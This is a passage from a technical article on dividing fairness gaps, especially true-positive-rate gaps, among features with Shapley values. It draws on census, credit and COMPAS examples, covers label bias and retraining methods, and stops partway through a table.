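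The published plots explain the demographic parity gap, not the TPR gap, and a feature's share of the first can't be used as its share of the second. In these data, a larger proportion of men than of women earn over $50,000, so a feature that helps the model identify high earners can widen the gap in positive predictions without widening the TPR gap. The network's demographic parity gap was 0.193, while the original model in the FairSHAP tests on the same data had an average TPR gap of 0.0735 between the sexes. This comparison is rough because the models were different.

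Marital status contributed more to the network's accuracy than any other feature, and it also contributed heavily to the gap. Begley and colleagues suggest weighing the two contributions to judge whether a feature is legitimate. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues view marital status differently, as a later section explains.

Begley and colleagues also corrected the model by freezing the original network and training a second one to adjust its scores so that the predictions revealed less about a person's sex. By additivity, each feature's share in the corrected model is its share in the original plus its share in the adjustment. The adjustment gave up some of the accuracy that came from sex, marital status and relationship, and used these three features to greatly reduce the gap. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features.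 This model still used sex as an input, but Begley and colleagues note that the second network can also work without it.

Additivity also holds for thresholded decisions if the analyst defines the adjustment as the corrected decision minus the original one. This difference is 1 for people who are approved only after the correction, −1 for people who are refused only after it, and 0 for everyone else. The adjustment's shares then explain only the decisions that changed.

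Correcting an existing model lost little accuracy compared with training a fair model from scratch. In separate tests on the Adult data, Begley and colleagues required equalised odds to within 0.02. With this training method, the best corrected model was 84.23% accurate and the best model trained from scratch was 84.33% accurate. At a limit of 0.01, the corrected model was still 83.53% accurate, but the accuracy of the model trained from scratch fell to 75.43% because it gave everyone the same prediction.

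### Training away the reliance on sex

Begley and colleagues then tried to manipulate their own shares, with a method similar to that of Dimanov and colleagues. They continued training the original network with an added penalty:

$$\alpha\,\bigl|\,f(x \text{ with sex}=1) - f(x \text{ with sex}=0)\,\bigr|$$

The penalty is how much a person's score changes when only the recorded sex changes, and α, set to 3, controls the penalty's strength. After 200 more training batches, the network no longer used sex. It had the same test accuracy as before and made the same prediction for more than 98% of people.

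Sex's share of the gap fell to zero, while the shares of marital status and relationship rose. The total gap fell only slightly, from 0.193 to 0.184. The network had switched to proxies for sex, which are easy to find in these data because the relationship column includes the categories "husband" and "wife".

Begley and colleagues call the zero a correct explanation, since the network's output no longer depends on the sex column. Anyone who looked only at this share would still misjudge the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that the sensitive feature's Shapley values are enough on their own for a linear model with independent inputs, where they are zero for everyone exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. The paper gives a counterexample for dependent inputs, which are normal in data about people.

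### What the claim of robustness covers

Begley and colleagues conclude that the features' shares of the gap are robust to manipulation because they add up to the whole gap. A model's owner can shift shares from one feature to another, but cannot reduce their total without reducing the gap. This is true, but the protection comes from measuring the gap, and splitting it with Shapley values adds no further protection.

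Even the total is protected only if the shares explain the decisions. If they explain the scores instead, an owner could equalise the two groups' mean scores among actual positives and still leave a large TPR gap, as in the example with scores of 0.55, 0.9 and 0.2.

The split between features has no such protection. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain that marginal removal creates impossible cases, such as a husband recorded as female, which affect the shares but no real decisions. The model's owner can therefore change the shares by changing the model's outputs for these cases.

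Suppose a lender's file has a column for sex and a second column that always matches it. The model uses only the first column, which produces a gap of 0.2. Marginal removal assigns 0.2 to sex and 0 to the copy. If the model used the copy instead, the shares would swap, although every decision would stay the same. Conditional removal assigns 0.1 to each column in both versions, because each column's value determines the other's.

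Frye and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the fairness paper, tested this on the same census data with the same kind of penalty. Their original and retrained networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Marginal removal gave sex a share of zero in the retrained network, while conditional removal explained both networks similarly. These shares divide the model's accuracy, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fairness gaps. The theoretical argument still applies to a TPR gap, because exact conditional removal evaluates the model only on combinations that occur in the data.

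Frye and colleagues trained a separate neural network to approximate conditional removal, so their shares also depend on that network's quality. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* objects that conditional methods depend too much on the data distribution, which makes their explanations misleading. It proposes limiting the evaluation to inputs within the model's domain of validity. For an audit where the owner has a reason to hide the use of sex, conditional removal still seems safer, because the owner can so easily produce a share of zero under marginal removal. An auditor limited to marginal removal could at least add up the shares of sex and its obvious proxies. In the example with two matching columns, this sum is 0.2 whichever column the model uses.

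### XPER and the true-positive rate

Another method that leaves the model unchanged is XPER, short for "explainable performance". Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, designed it to divide any measure of a model's performance among its features. The measure only has to be an average of contributions from individual people. Sensitivity, which is another name for the TPR, fits this form:

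$$\text{TPR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i\,\hat{y}_i}{\bar{y}}$$

Here yᵢ is person i's true label, ŷᵢ is the predicted label and ȳ is the proportion of positives in the data. XPER uses the predicted label rather than the score, so for a model with a threshold it splits the actual TPR among the features. It averages out absent features over the test data. Hué and colleagues argue against retraining on subsets of features, because a model that lacks relevant features can be misspecified, which would distort the shares.

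With no features present, the TPR equals the proportion of all people the model labels positive. Hué and colleagues interpret this benchmark as the TPR the model would have if the true outcome were unrelated to its inputs. In the loan example the benchmark is 0.5, so XPER's shares add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for group A and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for group B. These are the sums of the group averages in the earlier table, and their difference is the TPR gap of 0.3.

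The subtraction works only if both groups use the same reference data. If an auditor ran XPER on each group separately, the differences between the groups' shares would add up to the TPR gap minus the approval-rate gap, as with the separate all-applicant references in the loan example. Hué and colleagues do not compare groups, and they mention finding the features responsible for unfairness only as a possible future use.

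Their application used 7,440 car loans from an international bank, sampled so that 20% of the borrowers had defaulted. An XGBoost model predicted default from ten features. A positive here is a default, so a group's TPR is the share of its defaulters that the model flags. On the test data the TPR was only 23.99%.

Hué and colleagues report shares for the AUC, not for the TPR. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model scored 0.7521. By XPER, the amount borrowed accounted for about 40% of the improvement over guessing and job tenure for 18%, while the down payment contributed almost nothing. Averaging the absolute SHAP values of individual predictions gave the amount borrowed only 28%, and gave the car's price more than twice its XPER share. A feature's effect on predictions is therefore a poor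 guide to its contribution to the model's performance, and the same caution applies to explaining a TPR gap with ordinary SHAP rankings.

They also used XPER to improve the model by sorting borrowers into two clusters according to their individual XPER values and training a separate model for each. The TPR on the test data rose to 64.13% and the AUC to 0.912, whereas clustering on the features themselves gave 25.11% and 0.744. A lender may not be able to achieve this improvement, because an individual XPER value depends on whether the borrower defaulted, which nobody knows when the lender decides on the loan. Hué and colleagues assigned the test borrowers to clusters using the rule from the training data. If that rule used the test borrowers' own XPER values, the outcomes to be predicted helped determine which model was used for each borrower.

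## A simulated credit model whose errors are known

In a real audit nobody knows for certain what caused a gap, so it is hard to check whether the largest shares go to the right feature. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial from the SHAP software project, uses simulated borrowers to address this. It introduces known errors into the data and examines how the gap in average predicted risk between all women and all men is divided among the features. A TPR gap raises a further problem, because the recorded labels also determine who counts as an actual positive.

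### The simulated borrowers

The simulation has 10,000 people, about half of them women. Each person has four hidden traits, drawn at random between 0 and 1: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. Customer quality is the product of the four, and people default if their quality is in the lowest 40%. None of this depends on sex, so the true default rates of men and women differ only by chance.

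An XGBoost classifier with 500 trees predicts default from four features that imperfectly reflect the hidden traits: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. The developers calculated everyone's SHAP values and, for each feature, subtracted the men's average from the women's. They used 100 randomly chosen people as the reference. According to SHAP's documentation, supplying a reference selects marginal removal. Also according to the documentation, SHAP explains XGBoost's output in log-odds unless the user chooses another scale, so the shares divide the gap in mean log-odds of default.

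Each tree splits on a single feature, so the log-odds are a sum of four functions, one per feature. A feature therefore changes the gap by the same amount whichever coalition it joins. The reference cancels out, and any weights that add up to one give the same shares. The simulation is an easy test because it has none of the interaction that made the loan example depend on its reference.

### What the shares found

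| Scenario | Planted error | Women's predicted risk compared with men's | Features with a clear share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | About equal | None |
| B | Women's income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Women's defaults under-reported | About equal | None |
| E | As D, with a purchase score correlated with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
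| F | As E, with women's job history also under-reported | About equal | Job history (raises risk), purchase score (lowers it) |
| G | As F, with sex as an input | Lower | Job history (raises risk), sex (lowers it) |

The shares worked as hoped in B and C. In B, each woman's reported income was too low by a random amount of up to 30,000, on a scale from roughly 10,000 to 100,000. This made the model overestimate women's risk, which showed up in the share for reported income. In C, the error favoured women, and the share for late payments had the opposite sign.

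Scenario D put the error in the labels. The code recorded a default for the worst 40% of men but only for the worst 30% of women, so a quarter of the women's defaults were missing. No gap appeared, because none of the four features carries much information about sex. The model could not learn that women had fewer recorded defaults, so the missing defaults lowered its predictions for everyone.

In E the model also received a "brand X purchase score", which was one point higher for women on average. The model used the score as a proxy for sex and predicted lower risk for women, so the Shapley calculation assigned the resulting share of the gap to the score. An analyst who looked for a fault in the purchase data would find none, because the error was in the default records.

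*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. If the label error depends only on a person's group, the bias a model inherits is the difference in average error between the groups, multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal the group. The second factor is close to zero in D and clearly positive in E.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern in TPR gaps on real data. They changed the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but not in the test data. On the Adult data, where the other inputs predict sex very well (AUC 0.93), changing 20% of women's positive labels raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. On COMPAS, where the other inputs predict race less well (AUC 0.69), the gap did not change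 significantly even when they changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group.

Scenario F shows the clearest advantage of decomposing the gap over reporting a single number. Missing default records lowered women's predicted risk through the purchase score, while under-reported job history raised it. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall gap was too small to detect, but each feature's share was plainly visible. A woman who did not shop at brand X got no benefit from the purchase score to offset her under-reported job history, so she still looked riskier than she was.

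### From log-odds to the true-positive rate

To divide a TPR gap instead, the analyst keeps only the people with a recorded default and explains the model's yes-or-no decision, since a gap in mean scores can differ from a gap in decisions. The value of coalition S is then

$$v(S) = \text{mean of } \bar{D}_S(x) \text{ over women who defaulted} - \text{mean of } \bar{D}_S(x) \text{ over men who defaulted}$$

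The analyst calculates D̄_S(x) for one person by marginal removal, averaging the decisions over the 100 reference rows. Four features give only 16 coalitions, so the calculation can be exact. The threshold makes the features interact, because a late payment changes the decision only for someone whose other features put them near the threshold. The result therefore depends again on the reference rows and the weights.

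As in the car-loan study, a "positive" here is a default. A higher TPR does not benefit the people in the group, because a predicted default usually means a refusal or a higher price. Borrowers who would repay are the actual negatives, so an auditor would check whether they have equal chances of approval by comparing false-positive rates, or by swapping the labels so that repayment is the positive, as in the earlier loan example.

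In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) measured TPRs in this sense on 1.3 million real loans from LendingClub, an online lender. An XGBoost model flagged 72.8% of the defaulters who earned less than $50,000 a year, but only 56.0% of those who earned more than $100,000. The higher-income group has the lower TPR because its defaulters more often look like safe borrowers to the model.

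Restricting the data to recorded defaulters also changes the result of scenario D. Suppose the model flags 90% of the people in the worst 30% by quality and 50% of those between the 30th and 40th percentiles, regardless of sex. Out of every 100 people, 40 default and the model flags 27 + 5 = 32 of them, so the true TPR is 0.80 for both sexes. The women's records leave out the milder cases, so their recorded TPR is 0.90. A decomposition would divide this gap of 0.10 among the four features, although the model flags men and women of the same quality at the same rate. The shares would reflect only that recorded female defaulters are worse risks, on average, than recorded male defaulters.

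### A recorded gap of zero

Label errors can also hide a gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women default. The lender checks flagged accounts every month and finds every default among them. It checks the other accounts less carefully, and misses 20 of the women's defaults:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults on record | 100 | 80 |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 64 |
| Recorded TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
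| Defaults missing from the record | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the model | 0 | 0 |
| True TPR | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The recorded gap is zero, while the true gap, women minus men, is −0.16.

Dividing the gap among features cannot reveal this. A second lender could have an identical file in which the 20 women really did repay. Every input, label and prediction is the same for both lenders, so every coalition has the same value and every feature has the same share. Changing the reference, the method of removal or the weights does not help, because the results would still be identical for both files. Retraining does not help either, because it uses the same recorded labels. Individual shares may well be non-zero and cancel, as in scenario F, but they would be the same whether or not the lender had a true gap.

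Additivity shows exactly what is missing. If the men's records are complete and a fraction h of the women's defaults is not on record, then

$$\phi_i^{\text{true}} = \phi_i^{\text{recorded}} + h\,\bigl(\phi_i^{\text{hidden}} - \phi_i^{\text{found}}\bigr)$$

The last two terms are feature i's shares of the TPR among women whose defaults are unrecorded and among women whose defaults are recorded. With a common reference, the corrections add up to 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16, the true gap. The analyst would have to know which of the women recorded as repaying had actually defaulted to calculate these corrections.

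This happens only if the missing defaults are selective. If the lender had missed 20 of the women's defaults at random, the recorded TPR would still be about 0.64 and the gap would be visible. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) relies on this property. In its model of label bias, the most accurate classifier for the true labels still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels, so requiring equal opportunity during training can recover that classifier.

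Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, show what an analyst can conclude without knowing which cases are missing. If the analyst assumes that 20 of the women's defaults are missing, the model could have flagged anywhere from none to all of them, so the women's true TPR is between 64/100 and 84/100. The true gap is then between −0.16 and +0.04, which leaves its sign uncertain.

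Fogliato and colleagues applied this reasoning to COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The records show arrests, so people who reoffend without being caught count as negatives. The recorded TPR was 0.52 for white defendants, lower than for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that arrests captured all reoffending by Black defendants but missed some by white defendants. The true TPR for white defendants would then be even lower, unless at least 52% of the uncaught reoffenders had high-risk scores. They consider that unlikely, so under this assumption the true gap is probably wider than the recorded one.

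In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found that 69% of the benchmark data sets they examined had labels that only stand in for the outcome of interest.

Lenders face an extreme version of the problem because they see repayment only for the loans they approve. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that the TPR gap among people approved by the policy under review is always zero. Everyone in that sample is predicted to repay, so both groups' TPRs are 1 if repayment is the positive class, and 0 if default is. Data on loans approved under an older policy avoids this, but still lacks outcomes for the people that policy refused.

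Cleaning the data can make the problem worse. Some analysts delete labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions, assuming they are probably mistakes. Boddupalli tried a rule that discarded defaulters whose predicted probability of default was below 0.15. It removed 2.40% of the high-income defaulters and 0.38% of the low-income ones. Such a rule deletes only defaulters the model missed, and it deletes a larger share of defaulters from the group with the lower TPR, so the recorded gap narrows without any change in the model's decisions.

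### Several explanations for one share

Even with correct labels, a feature's share does not show why the feature differs between groups. In scenario B, reported income has a large share because the reports are wrong. SHAP's developers point out that income would also have a large share if women really earned less, and that the shares alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Their code has a setting for a real income difference, but none of the seven scenarios uses it. Better income records would make the model more accurate and more equal in scenario B. If the difference were real, better records would not remove it, and the lender would have to decide how to treat it.

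Scenario G added sex as an input to try to separate label errors from feature errors. The purchase score's share moved to sex, while job history's share didn't change. The developers took this to mean that sex had absorbed only the label error.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the model can also use sex to correct for errors in other features. Suppose the labels were right and the only error was in women's job history. Men and women would have the same recorded default rate, and a model with sex as an input would learn to predict that rate, on average, for both. Job history would raise women's predicted risk, so sex would have to lower it by about the same amount. Sex would then have a negative share even though every label was correct.

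A relevant fact missing from the inputs can have the same effect. Isley and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores of 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treating those scores as correct. The inputs were numerical summaries of the application documents. Changing an application's gender cues from female to male lowered its predicted score by 0.67 points, on a scale from 4 to 20. This difference almost disappeared when they used a broader set of inputs that included information on past student performance, so the model had apparently been using gender as a proxy for missing information. They conclude that label bias and missing variables are often indistinguishable in practice.

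The LendingClub loans show that a single feature's effect on the gap can have several explanations. When Boddupalli retrained the model without income, the TPR gap between high and low earners fell from 16.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Removing the interest rate as well reduced it to 3.6. The median rate was 14.49% for high-income defaulters and 15.31% for low-income defaulters, and the model treated a low rate as a sign of safety. Boddupalli attributes the difference in rates to underwriters' bias. But underwriters who judged risk correctly would also have charged high earners less if high earners were safer on average. Fawkes and colleagues suggest that the rate may also affect whether a borrower can repay, in which case the lender's pricing helps cause the defaults it records. An auditor could compare the default rates of high and low earners who paid the same interest rate. If high earners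 defaulted more often, that would suggest the underwriters had been too lenient with them.

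## Retraining on every subset of features: the Adult income data

Boddupalli measured the TPR gap for two subsets of the inputs by retraining the LendingClub model first without income, and then without both income and the interest rate. Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, train a model on every subset and combine the results with the Shapley formula. Each feature's share of the gap then depends on the learning method, the decision threshold and whether the analyst keeps the sign of the gap, but not on a reference sample.

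### The procedure

The analyst starts with labelled data split into a training part and a test part, two groups to compare, and a list of decision thresholds. The steps are:

1. Choose a subset A of the features, delete every other column, and train a model on the training part.
2. Score everyone in the test part with this model. For each threshold t on the list, label a person positive if the score is at least t.
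3. Record each group's TPR at each threshold.
4. Subtract the TPR that a random classifier would have, which is 1 − t.
5. Repeat for every other non-empty subset, and give the empty subset a value of zero.
6. Apply the Shapley formula separately for each group and each threshold.

For group G, the value of a subset is therefore

$$v_{t,G}(A) = \text{TPR}_{t,G}(A) - (1-t)$$

Each feature has one curve per group, showing how much the feature adds to that group's TPR at each threshold. Pelegrina and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the data into five parts, called folds, and test on each fold after training on the other four. They report the average and standard deviation over the folds.

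Almost all the computing time goes into step 1. Every subset except the empty one needs its own model, so m features require 2^m − 1 models per fold:

| Inputs | Models per fold | Models over five folds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 635 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 5,242,875 |

Extra thresholds require very little computation, because the analyst reuses the same scores. If one model took ten seconds to train, ten inputs would take about 14 hours and twenty would take about 20 months.

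The analyst can save time by sampling feature orders. Another way is to train a single model with randomly chosen features blanked out, so that it learns to predict from any subset. Covert and colleagues describe one such method. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point to alternatives to the Shapley value that require computation only in proportion to the number of features.

### The random classifier as baseline

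A random classifier gives each person a score drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Each person's score reaches the threshold t with probability 1 − t, so at a threshold of 0.3 both the TPR and the false-positive rate are 0.7. Pelegrina and Siraj (2022), in *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning*, used the same idea to divide a model's AUC among its features. They subtracted the 0.5 that guessing would achieve, so the features shared only the improvement over guessing.

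The baseline affects a group's shares only when a feature joins the empty coalition, a step with a weight of 1/m. Lowering the baseline by some amount therefore raises every feature's share by that amount divided by m.

A model trained on no features could serve as the baseline instead. It would give everyone the same score, the proportion of positives in the training data. With balanced classes and a threshold of 0.6, it would label nobody positive, so its TPR would be 0, compared with 0.4 for the random classifier. With ten features, switching to this baseline would add 0.04 to each feature's share of each group's TPR.

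In the gap between the groups the baseline cancels:

$$\bigl[\text{TPR}_{t,a}(A) - (1-t)\bigr] - \bigl[\text{TPR}_{t,b}(A) - (1-t)\bigr] = \text{TPR}_{t,a}(A) - \text{TPR}_{t,b}(A)$$

The model trained on no features has no TPR gap, and neither does any other baseline that treats the two groups alike. With such a baseline, the signed shares add up to the observed TPR gap at every threshold.

### Marital status and relationship

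Pelegrina and colleagues compared men with women in the Adult data, which Begley and colleagues had also used. They withheld sex from training and used ten inputs: age group, type of employer, education, marital status, relationship, race, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and native country. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To balance the classes, they randomly deleted lower earners, who were the majority, leaving 22,416 people.

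The model with all ten inputs labelled women as high earners less often than men, both among people who earned over $50,000 (a lower TPR) and among those who did not (a lower false-positive rate). Pelegrina and colleagues added the absolute gaps in these two rates to get an equalised-odds measure, which they divided among the inputs. Marital status and relationship contributed the most.

They explain this by the overlap between the two columns and by the fact that relationship is a well-known proxy for sex. The proxy explanation may be incomplete, because their marital status column made a similar contribution even though its categories (married, never married and other) don't reveal a person's sex as "husband" and "wife" do. A model that uses marriage to predict high income will tend to misclassify unmarried high earners. This produces a TPR gap if high-earning women are less often married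 than high-earning men, even if the model cannot distinguish women from men. An analyst could compare the two explanations by merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse" and retraining. If the gap hardly changed, the proxy explanation would look weak.

Pelegrina and colleagues then removed both columns and retrained. The two groups' TPRs moved much closer together, as did their false-positive rates, and the equalised-odds measure fell across the thresholds.

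Removing both columns at once was sensible. Suppose marital status alone, relationship alone and the two together would each produce a gap of 0.30. Each column's share is then 0.15, but dropping just one leaves the whole gap in place. Pelegrina and Siraj demonstrated this kind of split on 1,372 images of genuine and forged banknotes. One of the four inputs, variance, had a share of 31.08 percentage points of the AUC. When they added an exact copy, the original and the copy received 16.86 points each.

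The banknote data also show that a feature's share does not predict the effect of dropping it. Variance had a share of 31 points, but removing it lowered the AUC by 20 points, from 94.03% to 73.98%. Removing kurtosis and entropy, which had slightly positive shares, raised the AUC to 95.19%. An analyst who has retrained on every subset already has the model without the suspect features. For the Adult data, the analyst could look up the gap and the accuracy of all 1,023 models. The best result among so many would probably be partly luck, so that model would need to be tested on new data.

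Pelegrina and colleagues left the trade-off with accuracy to future work. The loss of accuracy may well be substantial, since marital status contributed more than any other feature to the accuracy of Begley and colleagues' network on the same data. The TPR gap could also narrow either because the new model correctly classifies more high-earning women or because it misses more high-earning men. A later section describes a test in which lenders dropped features to make a model fairer.

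Pelegrina and colleagues divided different gaps for the study's other two data sets. For COMPAS, they divided the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white defendants, and age group contributed the most. For law students, they divided the gap in the rate at which the model predicts that students will pass the bar exam, whether or not they did. The law school admission test score contributed most to the gap between white and non-white students. There was almost no gap between men and women.

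### The model in use and the models trained for comparison

Only one of the 1,023 models has all ten inputs, so the shares can miss a fault in the model that someone actually uses.

Suppose an employee adds a rule to the finished model that lowers the score of everyone who works part-time, and the rule widens the TPR gap by 0.10. Retraining on smaller subsets uses the original learning method without the rule, so only the value for the full feature set changes. That value enters each feature's share once, with a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of features. With ten features, every share rises by 0.01, so the share for weekly hours rises no more than the share for native country. Marginal removal would probably assign most of the change to weekly hours, because it runs the altered model instead of retraining.

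Retraining has an advantage over marginal removal when a model's owner has something to hide, provided the auditor does the training. The retrained models make predictions only for real people, so the owner cannot change the shares by altering outputs for impossible cases such as a female husband. In the earlier example with a sex column and an exact copy, retraining gives each column half the gap, whichever one the owner's model uses.

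*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) gives a different reason to retrain. Replacing a feature's values while keeping the model fixed makes the predictions worse whenever the model uses that feature, even if a model trained without it would do just as well. The paper argues that only a full refit is guaranteed to give such unneeded features no credit. Averaging over all subsets weakens this advantage, because an unneeded feature can still earn credit in subsets where it substitutes for a missing feature that is needed, as the copied banknote input did.

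The smaller models can also be poor substitutes for the full one, as Hué and colleagues warned. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) gives a medical example in which the full model contained a curved effect that came through the patient's disease state. The models refitted without disease state were linear, so they missed the curve. More flexible models could have recovered it, but their results would have varied more. Random forests are flexible enough to avoid much of the problem of missed curves, but they are more prone to variable results.

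Retraining seems best suited to a lender or employer deciding which columns to collect for the next model. It does little to explain why the current model treated two groups differently.

### Two effects that cancel

The equalised-odds measure takes the absolute value of each gap before the Shapley formula is applied, and this can hide features that work against each other. Suppose a model trained on x1 alone has a TPR gap of +0.2, a model trained on x2 alone has a gap of −0.2, and a model trained on both has no gap:

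| | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| x2 only | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of x1** | **+0.2** | **0** |
| **Share of x2** | **−0.2** | **0** |

With signed gaps, x1 adds 0.2 to the gap whether it joins the model first or second, and x2 subtracts 0.2. With absolute gaps, each feature adds 0.2 when it joins first and subtracts 0.2 when it joins second, so both average to zero. An analyst who saw two zeros might drop x2 as harmless and create a gap of 0.2. The simulated credit model had a similar pair of opposing effects in scenario F, which were visible because the tutorial kept the signs.

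The distortion can also occur when the overall gap is not zero. If the signed gaps are +0.3 for x1 alone, −0.1 for x2 alone and +0.2 for both, the Shapley shares are +0.3 for x1 and −0.1 for x2. Using the absolute values of the gaps changes the shares to 0.2 and 0, which hides the offsetting effect of x2.

Using absolute gaps instead of signed ones changes the shares at most in sign if every subset's gap has the same direction. For the Adult data, Pelegrina and colleagues describe the direction only for the model with all ten inputs. They also divided the sum of two absolute gaps among the features, so the result doesn't show how much of the TPR gap comes from marital status. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, who keep the signs, suggest that removing marital status would widen the unfairness gap in the census data. A later section examines this suggestion.

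The six-step procedure avoids the problem because it produces separate shares for each group's TPR. The analyst only has to subtract one group's shares from the other's. Pelegrina and colleagues also published group-by-group shares for the law students, so the signed version requires no new method or extra training.

### How the threshold changes the shares

Both TPRs are 1 at a threshold of 0, where everyone counts as positive, and 0 above the highest score, where nobody does. A gap can occur only between these extremes, and its size and direction can change with the threshold. In the COMPAS data, the gap in false-positive rates was roughly half as large at a threshold of about 0.35 as at 0.5, and it almost vanished at 0.8. Pelegrina and colleagues caution that a threshold of 0.8 might also reduce the TPR.

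The curves have a simple connection with the mean-score gap that Begley and colleagues explained. A group's TPR at threshold t is the share of its actual positives who score at least t. Averaging this over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives the mean score of those people:

$$\int_0^1 \text{TPR}_{t,G}(A)\,dt = \text{mean score of group } G\text{'s actual positives}$$

By additivity, averaging a feature's signed share over all thresholds gives its share of the mean-score gap. Values of opposite sign can cancel in this average. In the earlier example, one group's positives scored 0.55 and 0.55 and the other's scored 0.9 and 0.2, so the mean-score gap was zero. The TPR gap is +0.5 for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.55, and −0.5 for thresholds between 0.55 and 0.9. A curve across thresholds shows both gaps, which helps someone who has not yet chosen a threshold.

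Balancing the classes changes the probability that a threshold corresponds to. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports about three lower earners for every high earner in the cleaned Adult data. Deleting two-thirds of the lower earners to balance the classes triples everyone's odds of being a high earner, so a score of 0.5 from a model trained on the balanced data corresponds to a probability of about 0.25 in the original data.

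Balancing can drastically change the TPR gap for a small coalition. In the survey, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn over $50,000. A model trained only on sex would score everyone below 0.5 and label nobody positive, so the TPR gap would be 0. After balancing, the proportions are about 58% and 28%, so the same kind of model would label every man and no woman positive, and the gap would be 1. Sex was not an input in the study, but a strong proxy for it could have a similar effect when it is the first feature added.

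Balancing also brings the scores of weak models close to 0.5, since a model with little information gives everyone a score near the overall proportion of positives. Suppose a model trained on native country alone scores people born in the US at 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5 it labels all of them positive, but if a slightly different training sample produced a score of 0.49, it would label none of them positive. Small coalitions are therefore least stable at 0.5, the most common threshold, so it is useful to check the shares over a range of thresholds.

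### Small numbers of positives

Actual positives can be scarce even in a large data set. By the survey's figures, high-earning women make up 3.7% of the cleaned Adult data, or about 1,670 people. Balancing keeps all of them, but each of the five test folds contains about 335, compared with about 1,900 high-earning men. If the true TPR were 0.8 for both sexes, the gap measured in one fold would have a standard error of about 0.024. A large gap would still be detectable, but sampling error of this size could easily change the order of the minor features.

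A small change in the setup can make the gap disappear. In the same survey, a logistic regression trained on the Adult data, with no balancing reported, had TPRs of 0.319 for women and 0.301 for men. The rate was slightly higher for women, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.022. The direction of the gap that Pelegrina and colleagues found with their model and balanced data therefore may not hold for every classifier trained on the Adult data.

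With fewer positives, even a clear TPR gap can reverse from one sample to another. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) compared classifiers of people's occupations trained on samples of different sizes. For surgeons, the TPR gap between the sexes was negative in most samples but positive in some. The gaps were particularly unstable with samples of 10,000 and 20,000 people, whose test sets contained only 41 and 115 predicted surgeons.

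*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small group's TPR can take only a few values and therefore moves in jumps. It is undefined if the group has no positives. This matters when comparing groups defined by both race and sex. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) notes that some of these groups in the Adult data have fewer than 50 members. At the overall rate of high earners, a group of 50 would have two or three positives in each test fold, so changing the prediction for one of them would move the TPR by a half or a third.

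Taking absolute values of the gaps also biases them upward. Random errors in a signed gap are as likely to be negative as positive, so they cancel out over repeated samples. Taking absolute values prevents this, and Lum and colleagues prove that measures of this kind overstate differences between groups on average. If high-earning men and women both had a true TPR of 0.8, the absolute gap in one fold would average about 0.02. Spread over ten features, this adds only about 0.002 to a typical share. If one group had 20 positives per fold, the absolute gap would average about 0.07, even with no true difference.

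The standard deviation across folds captures part of this noise but probably understates the total, because any two of the five training sets have most of their people in common. Pelegrina and colleagues also seem to have balanced the data once, before splitting it. If so, the folds do not show how much the shares depend on which lower earners the balancing removed. Repeating the balancing with different random deletions would show this, but each repeat would require training another 5,115 models.

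## Features the model never reads: the COMPAS data

Pelegrina and colleagues left sex out of their models' inputs, so it could not receive a share of the gap between men and women. An analyst explaining a trained model can still add an unused column like sex to the list of players. Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model never reads should receive any of the gap, and its share depends on how the analyst removes features.

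### A copy of income

This example adds a third column, x3, to the data for the hand-worked loan classifier. The column always equals income, x1, and the model does not read it. The reference is the 200 pooled actual positives, of whom 130 have both the required income and a clean payment record, 20 have only the income, and 50 have only the clean record.

Under marginal removal, changing x3 never changes a decision, so x3 receives nothing and the other two features keep their earlier shares. Under conditional removal, a person known to have the required income gets a clean record with probability 0.867, because 130 of the 150 people with that income in the reference have one. Income alone gives TPRs of 0.9 × 0.867 = 0.78 in group A and 0.6 × 0.867 = 0.52 in group B, a gap of 0.26. The copy reveals the same fact, so it produces the same gap:

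| Features present | TPR gap, marginal removal | TPR gap, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
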